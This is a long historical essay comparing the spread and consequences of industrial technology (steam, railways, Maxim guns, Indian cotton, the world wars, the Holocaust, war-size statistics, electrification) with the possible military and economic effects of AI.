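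The Opium War only partly supports his argument. The steamer *Nemesis* carried just two heavy guns, and most of the firepower that broke the Chinese forts came from wooden sailing ships of a kind Britain already had in 1800. Steam mattered because it let the British bring those guns to a place too important for the emperor to lose.

China's greater manufacturing output gave it little advantage in the First Opium War. In 1800 China manufactured nearly eight times as much as Britain, and on Bairoch's figures it was probably still ahead in 1840. But Chinese craftsmen made silk, porcelain and cotton cloth by hand, and no workshop in the country built marine engines.

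### Quinine, railways and Maxim guns

Disease kept most Europeans out of the African interior until the nineteenth century. When a British expedition went up the Niger in 1841, about a third of the Europeans died, mostly of fever. In 1854 William Baikie took a steamer up the same river, gave his crew quinine every day and brought them all back alive. Chemists had first extracted quinine from the bark of a South American tree in 1820, and manufacturers soon produced it in bulk.

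Guns improved quickly too. At Abu Klea in Sudan, in January 1885, about 1,400 British soldiers fought some 3,000 followers of the Mahdi, a religious leader whose movement had overthrown Egyptian rule there. The British lost 74 men and killed about 1,100, or 15 for each man they lost. At Omdurman in September 1898, an army under Herbert Kitchener lost 48 men and killed about 12,000, or 250 for each man lost. By then the British had magazine rifles instead of single-shot ones. They also had Maxim guns, which used the recoil of each shot to load the next and could fire hundreds of rounds a minute.

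The Mahdists' tactics explain some of this difference. At Abu Klea they got close enough to break into the British formation, but at Omdurman their commander sent them across open ground in daylight.

Guns also don't explain why Britain held Sudan after the second campaign but not the first, because it won in battle both times. In 1885 the troops sent to rescue General Gordon reached Khartoum two days too late, and the government soon withdrew them. In the second campaign, Kitchener's engineers built a railway across the Nubian desert before the battle of Omdurman, so trains could carry food, ammunition and even gunboats, in sections, past the worst rapids on the Nile.

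The telegraph changed how governments ran distant wars. During the Opium War the British envoy, Charles Elliot, agreed terms in January 1841 that London rejected, and his replacement did not reach China until August. By the 1870s a telegram from London could reach India within hours.

### Cheap cloth in India

Indian spinners and weavers lost their markets mostly because British factories sold at lower prices. *Cotton Textiles And The Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Gupta) explains the change by unit labour cost, the wage divided by output per worker. In 1600 an unskilled Indian labourer earned little more than a fifth of the English wage. British wages were still more than four times Indian wages in the early eighteenth century, according to *Lancashire, India, and shifting competitive advantage in cotton textiles, 1700-1850* (Broadberry and Gupta 2009).

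If a British spinner earned five times as much as an Indian one, she had to spin more than five times as much for British yarn to have a lower labour cost. Nobody could do that by hand, but the mules of the 1790s raised a spinner's output far more than fivefold.

British exporters still took decades to overtake Indian producers. High wages for weavers and expensive raw cotton kept British costs up until after the Napoleonic Wars, and Indian cottons held half the West African market until then. In India, transport costs protected local producers for longer. Estimates that Broadberry and Gupta cite put Britain's share of the Indian market at 10 per cent in 1850, 60 per cent in the early 1880s and 50 per cent by 1910–14. Between 1850 and the early 1880s, railways reached the Indian interior and the Suez Canal opened, in 1869. By 1910–14, Indian-owned mills were winning back some of the market.

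These shares rest on an assumption about how much cotton each Indian used, so they could be far from the true figures. They also fit badly with Bairoch's index, in which Indian industrial output per head halved between 1830 and 1860. British cloth can't have done that much damage if it had only a tenth of the market in 1850. Lost exports explain some of the fall, but Bairoch probably overstated it. Indian living standards also began to fall well before the factories. Ideas for India's *Falling behind* dates the start of the decline to the seventeenth century, when textile exports were booming.

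British political power affected the contest between British and Indian cotton, though historians dispute how much. Parliament banned printed Indian calicoes in 1701 and most white ones in 1721, and kept restrictions in force until 1774. Some historians think this gave British cotton an important boost. Broadberry and Gupta judge the effect neutral, because merchants got round the bans and protected producers have less reason to innovate. Their trade figures support this view, since Britain still imported 600,000 to 800,000 pieces of Indian cloth a year for much of the period before 1750.

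In the nineteenth century, however, India could not use tariffs to protect its industry. Its British rulers abolished import duties on cotton goods in 1882, and when they brought duties back in the 1890s they put a matching tax on cloth from Indian mills. The United States, which taxed British manufactures heavily, became the world's largest industrial producer over the same period. American wages, schools and farmland were also very different from India's, so tariffs alone don't explain the contrast.

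### What came before the factories

Hoffman's main objection to an industrial explanation is that much of the conquest came first. Excluding Europe itself, which makes up 8 per cent of the world's land, Europeans held 27 per cent in 1800 and 76 per cent in 1914. They had therefore taken more than a third of the later total when the industrial revolution had barely begun in Britain. When Hoffman redid the count for 1800, he got 36 to 51 per cent, depending on how much of the land they claimed in the Americas and Siberia Europeans actually controlled. At the top of that range, more than half of the conquest came before industrialization.

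The early victories were also lopsided. The Portuguese captured the port of Malacca, in what is now Malaysia, while outnumbered nearly twenty to one. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 167 men, defeated an Inca imperial guard of more than 5,000 and seized the emperor. Epidemics helped the Europeans in the Americas, but Hoffman points out that Chinese or Ottoman invaders would have had the same immunity, and that the Portuguese gained nothing from disease in Asia.

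He credits gunpowder weapons, along with the drill, fortresses and supply systems that went with them. The Chinese invented gunpowder, but he argues that Europeans got better at using it because they were in a "tournament", a contest where rivals exert enormous effort for a prize. European rulers fought one another almost constantly for land and glory, spent huge sums on war and learned from their mistakes. India also had constant wars, but its armies mostly adopted weapons that Europeans had improved.

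Headrick and Hoffman disagree less than it seems. Hoffman explains why Europeans had a lead in 1800, while Headrick explains why they could do so much more with it by 1900. Hoffman also accepts that the lead widened in the nineteenth century, when research replaced trial and error, and that the conquest of Africa followed. Europeans had conquered 84 per cent of the globe by 1914, but even that figure understates their reach. Peter Turchin, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, an essay on Hoffman's book, notes that uncolonized states such as China were not truly independent.

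Conquerors also depended on local people. Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec capital with 904 Europeans and some 75,000 Native American allies. Hoffman argues, fairly, that the allies joined because they could not win without Spanish technology, but Cortés also could not have won without them. Britain ruled India with an army that in 1857 had about five Indian soldiers for every European, and it paid them from Indian taxes. Indian bankers had lent the East India Company money for its wars. More than two-thirds of Kitchener's 25,800 men at Omdurman were Egyptian or Sudanese. If AI could do the work of local soldiers and officials, a conqueror would need far fewer willing people there, just as a ruler might need fewer willing citizens at home.

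Industrial countries sometimes lost. In March 1896 the Ethiopian emperor Menelik II, with perhaps 100,000 men, defeated an invading Italian army of fewer than 18,000 at Adwa and killed about 6,000 of them. He had bought many modern rifles from European suppliers, including Italians. Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence that year. Rifles were no longer enough in 1935, when Italy invaded again with aircraft and poison gas and took the capital within eight months.

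### How Japan caught up

American steamships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and the treaties that followed held its tariffs down for decades. After 1868 a new government sent officials abroad to study, hired foreign engineers, and introduced conscription and compulsory schooling. Private mills bought British spinning machines and ran them day and night. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

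Japan defeated Russia in the war of 1904–05, although in 1900 it had 2.4 per cent of world manufacturing and Russia had 8.8 per cent. Japan fought close to home, while Russia supplied its army over thousands of miles of railway and sent a fleet halfway round the world. Japan's battleships came from British yards. Japan had an advantage over Ethiopia because it also trained the engineers and officers to run the weapons it bought, and went on to build its own.

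Japan also lacked high tariffs yet still industrialized, which weakens the claim that their absence ruined Indian industry. But Japan's government could subsidize factories and place orders with them, while India's government answered to London.

Few countries followed as quickly. The economist Agustín Bénétrix finds that less industrialized countries tended to catch up only between 1920 and 1990, and that industry in the poorer countries grew fastest from 1950 to 1973. Bairoch's index also gives a rough measure of Britain's lead in years. The table shows when Britain reached each country's 1913 level, assuming steady growth between Bairoch's dates.

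| | Index in 1913 | Britain reached this level about | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 85 | 1878 | 35 |
| France | 59 | 1856 | 57 |
| Italy | 26 | 1831 | 82 |
| Russia | 20 | 1813 | 100 |

China and India were below the level Britain had reached in 1750. The United States, at 126, had overtaken it.

### Inventing first or using widely

Some writers expect a lead in AI to produce dominance more like Britain's at Omdurman. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let one group take control of the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI able to do research could compress decades of military progress into a few years. A lead of a year or two might then be as decisive as America's technological lead over Iraq in 1991.

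The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that leading in invention is enough to make a country powerful. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) compare AI to electricity, which has wide uses, and contrast both with narrower technologies such as submarines. They argue that a general technology improves armed forces slowly and in many places at once, and that much of its effect comes through a more productive economy. The British navy began firing guns electrically in the early 1870s, but it took until 1914 to equip half its battle fleet with director firing, a system for aiming a ship's guns together. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899, but it took about fifteen years to adopt it fully because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

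Russia's experience shows that invention alone was not enough for military power. In 1904 its forces were the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but the country had no leading electrical companies and too few trained technicians. At Tannenberg in 1914 the Germans could listen to Russian marching orders over the radio, and they captured 100,000 men.

Russia was poorer than Britain, so its general backwardness might explain this. Ding and Dafoe therefore looked at submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills. Russia nearly kept up there, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, some of them as good as any abroad. The check is clever but imperfect, because Russia relied on Germany for the engines. Ding and Dafoe also concede that a single case can't establish a general rule.

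Omdurman fits their theory better than it first appears to. Britain could have sold Maxim guns to anyone, but the railway, shipyards and engineers behind Kitchener's army were much harder to buy.

In a later book Ding extends the argument to economic power. He thinks historians have focused too much on which country made the great inventions and too little on which one spread them most widely. Around 1900 Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained many more people to use machine tools across its industries, and its economy grew faster.

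His theory predicts that AI will change warfare slowly, and that countries that are behind will struggle to leap ahead by building a few AI weapons. It also predicts that they won't catch up automatically, so an advantage based on wide use of AI could last for decades.

### Leads of a few months

In 2026 the best open AI models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by a few months. A lead that short would have mattered little in the nineteenth century, but it matters more when progress is faster. On Bairoch's index, British industrial output per head grew by about 3.2 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860. At that rate, a country 22 years behind Britain would have had half Britain's industrial output per head. If some useful AI ability doubled every six months, a developer six months behind would be at half the leader's level.

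A state with a technological lead still needs time to use it. Hiram Maxim invented his gun in 1884, fourteen years before Omdurman, and Kitchener's campaign took more than two years. A state six months ahead in AI would have to design, build and field new weapons before its rival caught up, and building factories and training soldiers are harder to speed up than developing software.

A short lead is most dangerous if it grows. If AI does more of the research at the leading developer, its systems might double in ability every six months while its rival's double every eight. A twofold gap would then become fourfold in two years. Copying narrows the gap, because followers read the leader's papers, hire its staff and train their models on its models' output.

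Nuclear weapons are another reason to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not gain lasting control over the Soviet Union. Unlike the Mahdists, a state with nuclear missiles on submarines could still threaten to retaliate against an enemy with better AI, unless the AI could find the submarines or stop the missiles. A decisive lead therefore seems possible, but a few months' advantage alone is unlikely to produce one unless AI speeds up weapons production as much as it speeds up research.

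The gap between open and closed models may also mislead. It covers only released models, and companies may have stronger ones they keep to themselves. A country that downloads an open model is somewhat like Menelik with his imported rifles. It has a good copy of one product, but using it on a large scale takes data centres, electricity and people who know how to apply it.

For most countries, the decline of Indian weaving is probably a more useful warning than the battle of Omdurman. Countries that sell programming, bookkeeping or call-centre work abroad could lose those exports to AI, as Indian weavers lost theirs to Lancashire's mills. The weavers kept most of their home market for decades because cloth was expensive to move inland, whereas AI services are delivered over a data connection. But an independent country can tax or regulate foreign AI, a power colonial India did not have over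 foreign cloth. Local firms can also build on open models, much as Bombay's mill owners used British machines.

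## The world wars and industrial mass killing

In 1914 the industrial countries, several of which had recently used steamers and machine guns to conquer much of Africa and Asia, went to war with one another. The two world wars killed nearly 90 million people by mid-range estimates, the worst outcome that people blame on industrialization. Industrialization is harder to blame for these deaths than for the ruin of the handloom weavers, because the deaths also depended on governments deciding to go to war, whereas power looms ruined the weavers just by making cheap cloth.

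### Railways, shells and explosives

Before railways, an army moved at walking pace and could not grow much larger than the surrounding farms could feed. In August 1914 German troop trains crossed the Rhine at Cologne about every ten minutes for over two weeks. The timetables, which staff officers had written years earlier, left politicians little time to negotiate. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could finish mobilizing, so when Russia began to mobilize, German generals wanted to attack in the west immediately. On 1 August the Kaiser asked whether the army could go east instead. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men.

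Railways also made the war longer. Defenders could bring fresh troops by train to a gap in their line faster than attackers could advance through it on foot.

Generals tried to break the deadlock with artillery. British guns fired about 1.5 million shells in the week before the battle of the Somme in 1916, but the Germans still killed more than 19,000 British soldiers on the first day. Shells suited mass production because they were identical and an army used each one only once. The British army ran so short of shells in 1915 that the government set up a Ministry of Munitions, which built its own factories and hired many women.

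The capacity to produce more each year affects how deadly a war becomes. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied year-by-year deaths in wars from 1946 to 2008 and found that escalation is fundamental to how large wars become. They expect repeated escalation to be difficult, because a country has to keep building new capacity or taking resources from civilians. An industrial economy can do both on a scale that a farming economy can't.

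Explosives need nitrates, which before the First World War came mostly from mines in Chile. The British blockade cut Germany off from this supply. But the chemist Fritz Haber had shown in 1909 how to make ammonia using nitrogen from the air, and BASF had opened a plant in 1913 that used his process to make fertilizer. During the war BASF used the same process to supply nitrates for explosives, and Germany could hardly have fought for four years without it. Fertilizer made this way now helps to feed about half the world's population, so Haber's process has kept far more people alive than the explosives killed.

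Powered flight was less than eleven years old when the First World War began. Orville Wright later wrote that he and his brother had expected their invention to make further wars practically impossible. In 1944 American factories built about 96,000 aircraft, and at its peak Ford's plant at Willow Run, Michigan, finished a heavy bomber roughly every hour. On one night in March 1945, about 280 American bombers burned much of eastern Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people.

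Governments also used censuses and civil registers to find men of military age, and ration offices to divide up food. Between 1914 and 1918 the states at war put more than 60 million men into uniform. A country where most people had to work the fields could not have spared so many men for so long.

### The bomb as a factory product

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found evidence that neutrons could split uranium atoms. They were not looking for a weapon, but less than seven years later the United States had one. The physics was only a small part of the work, because the kind of uranium that a bomb needs makes up 0.7 per cent of the natural metal, and separating it takes enormous plants.

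The physicist Niels Bohr had thought an atomic bomb impossible unless a country turned itself into a factory. Another physicist, Edward Teller, recalled Bohr telling him later that the Americans had done exactly that. The American project cost about 2 billion dollars and employed some 130,000 people at its peak, most of them building or running the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. The two bombs used in August 1945, each dropped by a single aircraft, killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of the year.

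### Deaths in the two wars and in earlier ones

Comparing the world wars with earlier catastrophes requires the number of deaths and the world population at the time. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) gives both for 565 conflicts over two thousand years, and the table uses its figures for four of the wars. The table's estimate of 20 to 30 million deaths in the Taiping rebellion comes from Outlook India's *As Israel-Iran War Threat Looms, A Look Back At History's Deadliest Conflicts*. For the Thirty Years' War, The National Interest's *The Most Destructive Conflicts in Human History* gives 11.5 million deaths, but many historians prefer 4.5 to 8 million. The shares of the world population killed in these two wars are calculated using populations of 1.25 billion and 550 million respectively.

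| War | Deaths (millions) | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms, China, 220–280 | 38 (36–40) | 19% |
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 13 (8–36) | 5.4% |
| Thirty Years' War, 1618–1648 | 4.5–11.5 | 0.8–2.1% |
| Taiping rebellion, China, 1850–1864 | 20–30 | 1.6–2.4% |
| First World War, 1914–1918 | 15 (15–18) | 0.9% |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 73 (48–85) | 3.2% |

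The Second World War killed the most people, but two Chinese wars fought long before factories existed may have killed a larger share of humanity. The Chinese figures are very uncertain. Historians long estimated deaths in the An Lushan rebellion from tax censuses, which missed survivors because fewer officials were left to count them. Cirillo and Taleb think the true toll could be a tenth of the usual figure. Historians also tend to group decades of separate fighting under one name, which makes old wars look bigger.

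The Second World War stands out more for its speed. It killed about half of one per cent of the world's people each year, while the Three Kingdoms wars killed about a third of one per cent, even if their reported toll is taken at face value. Only the An Lushan rebellion seems to have killed faster, and its reported toll may be badly exaggerated.

The causes of death also changed. According to Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel's *After the Hemoclysm*, only about 100,000 of the tens of millions who died in the Taiping rebellion were soldiers killed in action. Most of the others died from hunger, disease or massacres. In every war before the Second World War, American forces lost more men to infectious disease than to the enemy. Armies without factories could therefore cause tens of millions of deaths, mainly by ruining harvests and spreading disease. In the Second World War, battle deaths came to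 about 16.6 million, less than a quarter of the total, and huge numbers of civilians still starved. But governments could now also kill large numbers of civilians directly and from a distance.

### The Holocaust

Nazi Germany and its allies and collaborators murdered six million Jews. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's breakdown in *How Many People did the Nazis Murder* shows that somewhat less than half of the killing fits the industrial process many people picture, with trains carrying victims to gas chambers.

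| How the perpetrators killed | Jewish victims |
|---|---|
| At five killing centres, mostly with poison gas | About 2.7 million |
| In mass shootings and related massacres | About 2 million |
| In ghettos, labour camps and concentration camps, through hunger, disease and brutality | 800,000 to 1 million |
| In other acts of violence outside camps and ghettos | At least 250,000 |

Railways brought victims to the killing centres from across occupied Europe. In less than two months in 1944, 147 trains took about 437,000 Jews from Hungary to Auschwitz, roughly 3,000 people in each. Officials used modern state records to find victims. Dutch registers, for example, listed each resident's religion, and the Germans and their helpers murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands. The SS gassed people at Auschwitz with Zyklon B, a pesticide supplied by the chemical industry, and at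 Treblinka with engine exhaust.

The museum's *Killing Centers* describes "assembly-line methods" of killing. These methods let a small number of willing killers murder people on a vast scale. Some 30 SS men and about 100 auxiliary guards ran Treblinka and forced Jewish prisoners to do much of the labour. They murdered around 925,000 Jews there in little more than a year.

The shootings needed no special technology. Germans and their collaborators shot Jews near their homes in more than 1,500 cities, towns and villages. Mobile units shot more than half a million people in nine months, according to National Geographic's *How the Holocaust happened in plain sight*. The Germans also caused the deaths of around 3.3 million Soviet prisoners of war, largely by starving them and exposing them to the cold.

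Industry made the Nazi genocide more complete, though it does not explain why the Nazis wanted to commit it. Without railways and gas, they would still have murdered millions of people, but they would probably have reached fewer of the Jews of western and southern Europe.

### How rare is a very large war?

Whether the world wars were freak events or a normal risk depends partly on how the sizes of wars are distributed. Human heights cluster around an average, and nobody is ten times the average height. War deaths have a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that extreme cases are rare but much more common than they would be if war deaths clustered as heights do. If American heights kept their current average but were distributed like war deaths, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building (Clauset 2019, *On the frequency and severity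 of interstate wars*).

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, proposed the formula for wars in the middle of the twentieth century:

Pr(x) ∝ x^(−α)

The probability that a war kills x people is proportional to x raised to the power −α. The larger α is, the faster big wars become rare. Clauset fitted the formula to wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that α is about 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. To get the probability that a war kills at least x people, we add up the probabilities of every size from x upwards, which lowers the exponent by one:

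Pr(at least x) = (x / 7,061)^(−0.53)

A war at least ten times as deadly is therefore only about 3.4 times rarer (10^0.53). Given the margin of error in α, the figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 4. Out of 100 wars that pass the threshold of 7,061 deaths, about 30 will pass 70,000, 9 will pass 700,000 and two or three will pass 7 million.

Wars that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common, so together they account for about three times as many deaths. Most of the deaths therefore come from the few largest wars. The average number of deaths per war never stabilizes, because one new war can outweigh all the earlier ones.

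Cirillo and Taleb found a similarly heavy tail when they counted civilians as well as soldiers. Taken literally, their formula gives an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than exist. After correcting for this limit, they estimated that the true average for large conflicts is about twice the recorded average. Past wars alone understate the danger because the record happens not to include the very worst cases.

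### Has war declined since 1945?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that most kinds of violence have fallen over the centuries. He devoted part of the book to the "long peace", the historian John Gaddis's name for the absence of war between great powers since 1945. Taleb called the long peace a statistical illusion. In the data he compiled with Cirillo, conflicts that killed at least 5 million people were on average about 93 years apart, and the gaps varied widely, so seventy years without one is no evidence that the risk has changed.

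Clauset used simulations to test whether the long peace could be luck. He kept the historical dates of wars but drew the size of each one at random from the whole record, as if nothing had changed in 1945. In 62 per cent of the simulated histories there was a peace at least as long, and with as few large wars, as the real one from 1940 to 2003, and in 11 per cent there was a burst of violence like that of 1914–1939. Under this model, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43 per cent per century. He calculated that the peace would have to last about another hundred years after 2003 to show with confidence that it wasn't luck.

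The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). According to Reiter's review, *Only the Dead and the Future of War* (2020), the book's main finding is that wars between states have not become more or less frequent overall since 1816. There were large swings within that period. According to Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the median rate at which countries started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. Braumoeller found no significant change in how deadly wars were once they began.

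Pinker replied to Taleb in *Fooled by Belligerence* that the long peace describes the past and was not meant as a forecast. He thought luck was an unlikely explanation because conscription, military budgets and territorial conquest had declined too. If luck alone explained the peace, France and Germany would be as likely to fight now as they were in 1913. He also pointed out that wars can become less likely while the worst possible war becomes more destructive. This seems to me the most useful point in the dispute, since the two sides are often arguing about different risks.

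The choice of data may also bias the result. Clauset used the standard list of 95 wars between states. Spagat and colleagues object that it leaves out most colonial wars, because before the 1920s it counts a war only if Britain or France recognized both sides as states. It therefore shows no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. They used a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. In that list, about 1.34 wars began each year up to 1950. At that rate, about 82 would have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few wars would be below one in 10,000.

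The evidence is weaker for the biggest wars, because the newer list has only 14 in which more than 100,000 soldiers died in action, four of them after 1950. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) found a probable change around 1950 even in the older list, but it modelled wars of every size, while Clauset's formula covers the larger ones. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found changes around both 1910 and 1950, which suggests that the age of the world wars differed from the decades on either side.

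Wars have probably become less frequent since 1950, but nobody has shown that another war on the scale of the Second World War has become less likely.

### Ideology, states and the peace since 1945

Many people would say that ideology and governments caused the killing, and that industry only supplied the tools. Britain and the United States had as much industry as Germany but did not build killing centres. In Rwanda in 1994, the organizers of a genocide got people to murder at least half a million others in about a hundred days, and many of the victims were killed with machetes.

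This is right about the motive, but industry also affected the politics. Railway timetables shortened the time for diplomacy in 1914. The Depression, a crisis of industrial economies, helped the Nazis rise from under 3 per cent of the vote in 1928 to 37 per cent in July 1932. The size of a war also depends on the means to fight it. The governments of 1914 expected a much shorter war, and it might have been shorter if their factories had been unable to replace the shells they fired.

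The peace between industrial powers since 1945 is a better reason for hope. Trade, democracy and international institutions probably helped, as Reiter argues. Fear of nuclear weapons probably helped too, in which case industry's most destructive product has also prevented wars. But Spagat and colleagues cite research showing that the Korean War nearly became nuclear, and the world may have come even closer to nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

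Reiter noted in July 2020 that the world had gone seventeen years without a war between states, with the arguable exception of the fighting between Russia and Ukraine. He thought this was the longest such period since before Napoleon. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine nineteen months later.

### What a good first century is worth

The First World War began 150 years after James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny. As late as 1913, an economist could have cited rising wages, longer lives and almost a century without a general war in Europe as evidence that industrialization was safe.

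We can use Clauset's model to estimate how much a long period without a major war tells us about the risk of one. The model implies a war as deadly as the Second World War about once every 161 years. At that rate, the chance of going 50 years without one is about 73 per cent. At half that rate, it is about 86 per cent. Somebody who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should, after 50 years without such a war, be only 54 per cent confident in the lower one. A few years without an AI catastrophe tell us even less, unless the risk is very high.

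The harm came late because it depended on later inventions, including cheap steel, synthetic ammonia, aircraft and nuclear fission, which nobody could have foreseen by inspecting a cotton mill in 1800. Outsiders sometimes foresaw more than inventors did. The financier Jan Bloch predicted in 1898 that a war between great powers would become a long stalemate between entrenched armies, and H. G. Wells put "atomic bombs" in a novel in 1914, but neither warning changed what governments built.

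People are asking about the dangerous uses of AI much earlier than they did with industrial technology. More than 100 experts produced the International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The report treats biological and chemical weapons as a serious risk. Several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, according to Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026). The report also covers cyberattacks, since AI can find flaws in software and write malicious code.

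Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* gives a cautious account of how much the danger has grown. It explains that AI can write laboratory instructions and help fix failed experiments, but that practical barriers to producing a weapon remain. Military use of AI is a separate concern, and in 2023 the UN Secretary-General called for a treaty by 2026 on weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

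The atomic bomb took about 130,000 workers and a government willing to pay them, which is one reason only a handful of countries have ever built one. A biological weapon would need fewer people because a contagious pathogen makes its own copies. If AI supplied the skill it lacked, a small group with no state behind it could do enormous damage. The argument that only states and their ideologies kill on the largest scale would then be much less reassuring.

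## How fast steam spread and how fast AI is spreading

Industrial technology took more than a century to produce its worst weapons, and many of its benefits also arrived late, partly because machines spread slowly. People who expect AI to disrupt more lives than mechanization did often mean that similar changes will happen in far less time. AI is improving and gaining users much faster than steam or electricity did, but its measured effect on output is still small.

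### Steam after Watt

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Sixty-one years later, steam supplied Britain with only as much power as water wheels did. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used these estimates:

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Steam's share of steam, water and wind power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 21% |
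| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 98% |

Watt's engine worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so a mill beside a good stream had little reason to buy one. High-pressure engines used less than half as much coal for the same power. They were profitable early in Cornwall's tin mines, where coal was very expensive, but most textile mills had to wait until the early 1840s for a better boiler. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of Britain's steam power, and farms used hardly any.

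Crafts estimated steam's contribution to growth by adding two effects. The first is the growth in steam power per worker, weighted by steam engines' share of national income. Between 1850 and 1870, steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 per cent a year and engines earned about 1.2 per cent of income, so the extra power added 0.012 × 5.2, or about 0.06 percentage points, to yearly growth in output per worker. The second effect, the saving from cheaper power, added another 0.06. Railways added 0.26 by the same method, bringing the total for steam to 0.38.

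| Technology | Period | Added to yearly growth in output per worker (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computers, software and telecoms, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to growth before 1830, which helps explain why output per worker grew so slowly in those years. Crafts put the delay between Watt's engine and its main effect on growth at about 80 years. In the published article, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), he put the peak of that effect at about a hundred years after Watt. Both estimates are consistent with the peak period, which began 81 years after Watt's patent and ended 101 years after it.

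The method leaves out steam's indirect benefits to other industries, such as letting factories cluster in cities. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850 and may have been much larger afterwards. If so, counting them would increase steam's estimated effect but not make it appear earlier.

### Electric motors in old factories

Electricity took about half as long as steam to spread. American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* reports that in 1900 motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove American factory machines. Their share passed half by 1919 and reached nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

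In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned steel shafts that hung from the ceilings and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected every machine to a shaft. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and if the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Only in the 1920s did many factories put a motor on every machine. Once the shafts were gone, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter, single-storey buildings, and shut down one department without stopping the others.

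Most of the benefit came from this rearrangement, which required a new factory. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, argued that the delay was long largely because owners would have lost money by scrapping steam-era plants that still worked. He was trying to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by 1990, and the growth rates for 1996–2001 suggest his comparison was good.

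Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and 3.1 per cent a year afterwards, by Devine's figures. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that output relative to labour and capital combined grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, as one would expect if they were all adopting the same technology.

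David and Wright credit higher wages as well as electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s the hourly pay of industrial workers, adjusted for prices, was 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade before. Higher wages give employers more reason to reorganize a factory, much as Allen thinks high wages made the first spinning machines worth using. Without expensive labour, factories might have electrified even more slowly.

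### How quickly AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its headline figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's results, which are mostly for software tasks. The figure was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT in 2022. It rose to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

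METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of these tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It has grown from 30 seconds to 40 hours in four years, a 4,800-fold increase. The cost of one steam horsepower for a year fell from £33.50 in 1760 to £4 in 1910, about an eightfold drop in 150 years. Task length and cost are different measures, so the ratio between them is not meaningful, but the gap is wide enough that some other pair of measures would probably show it too.

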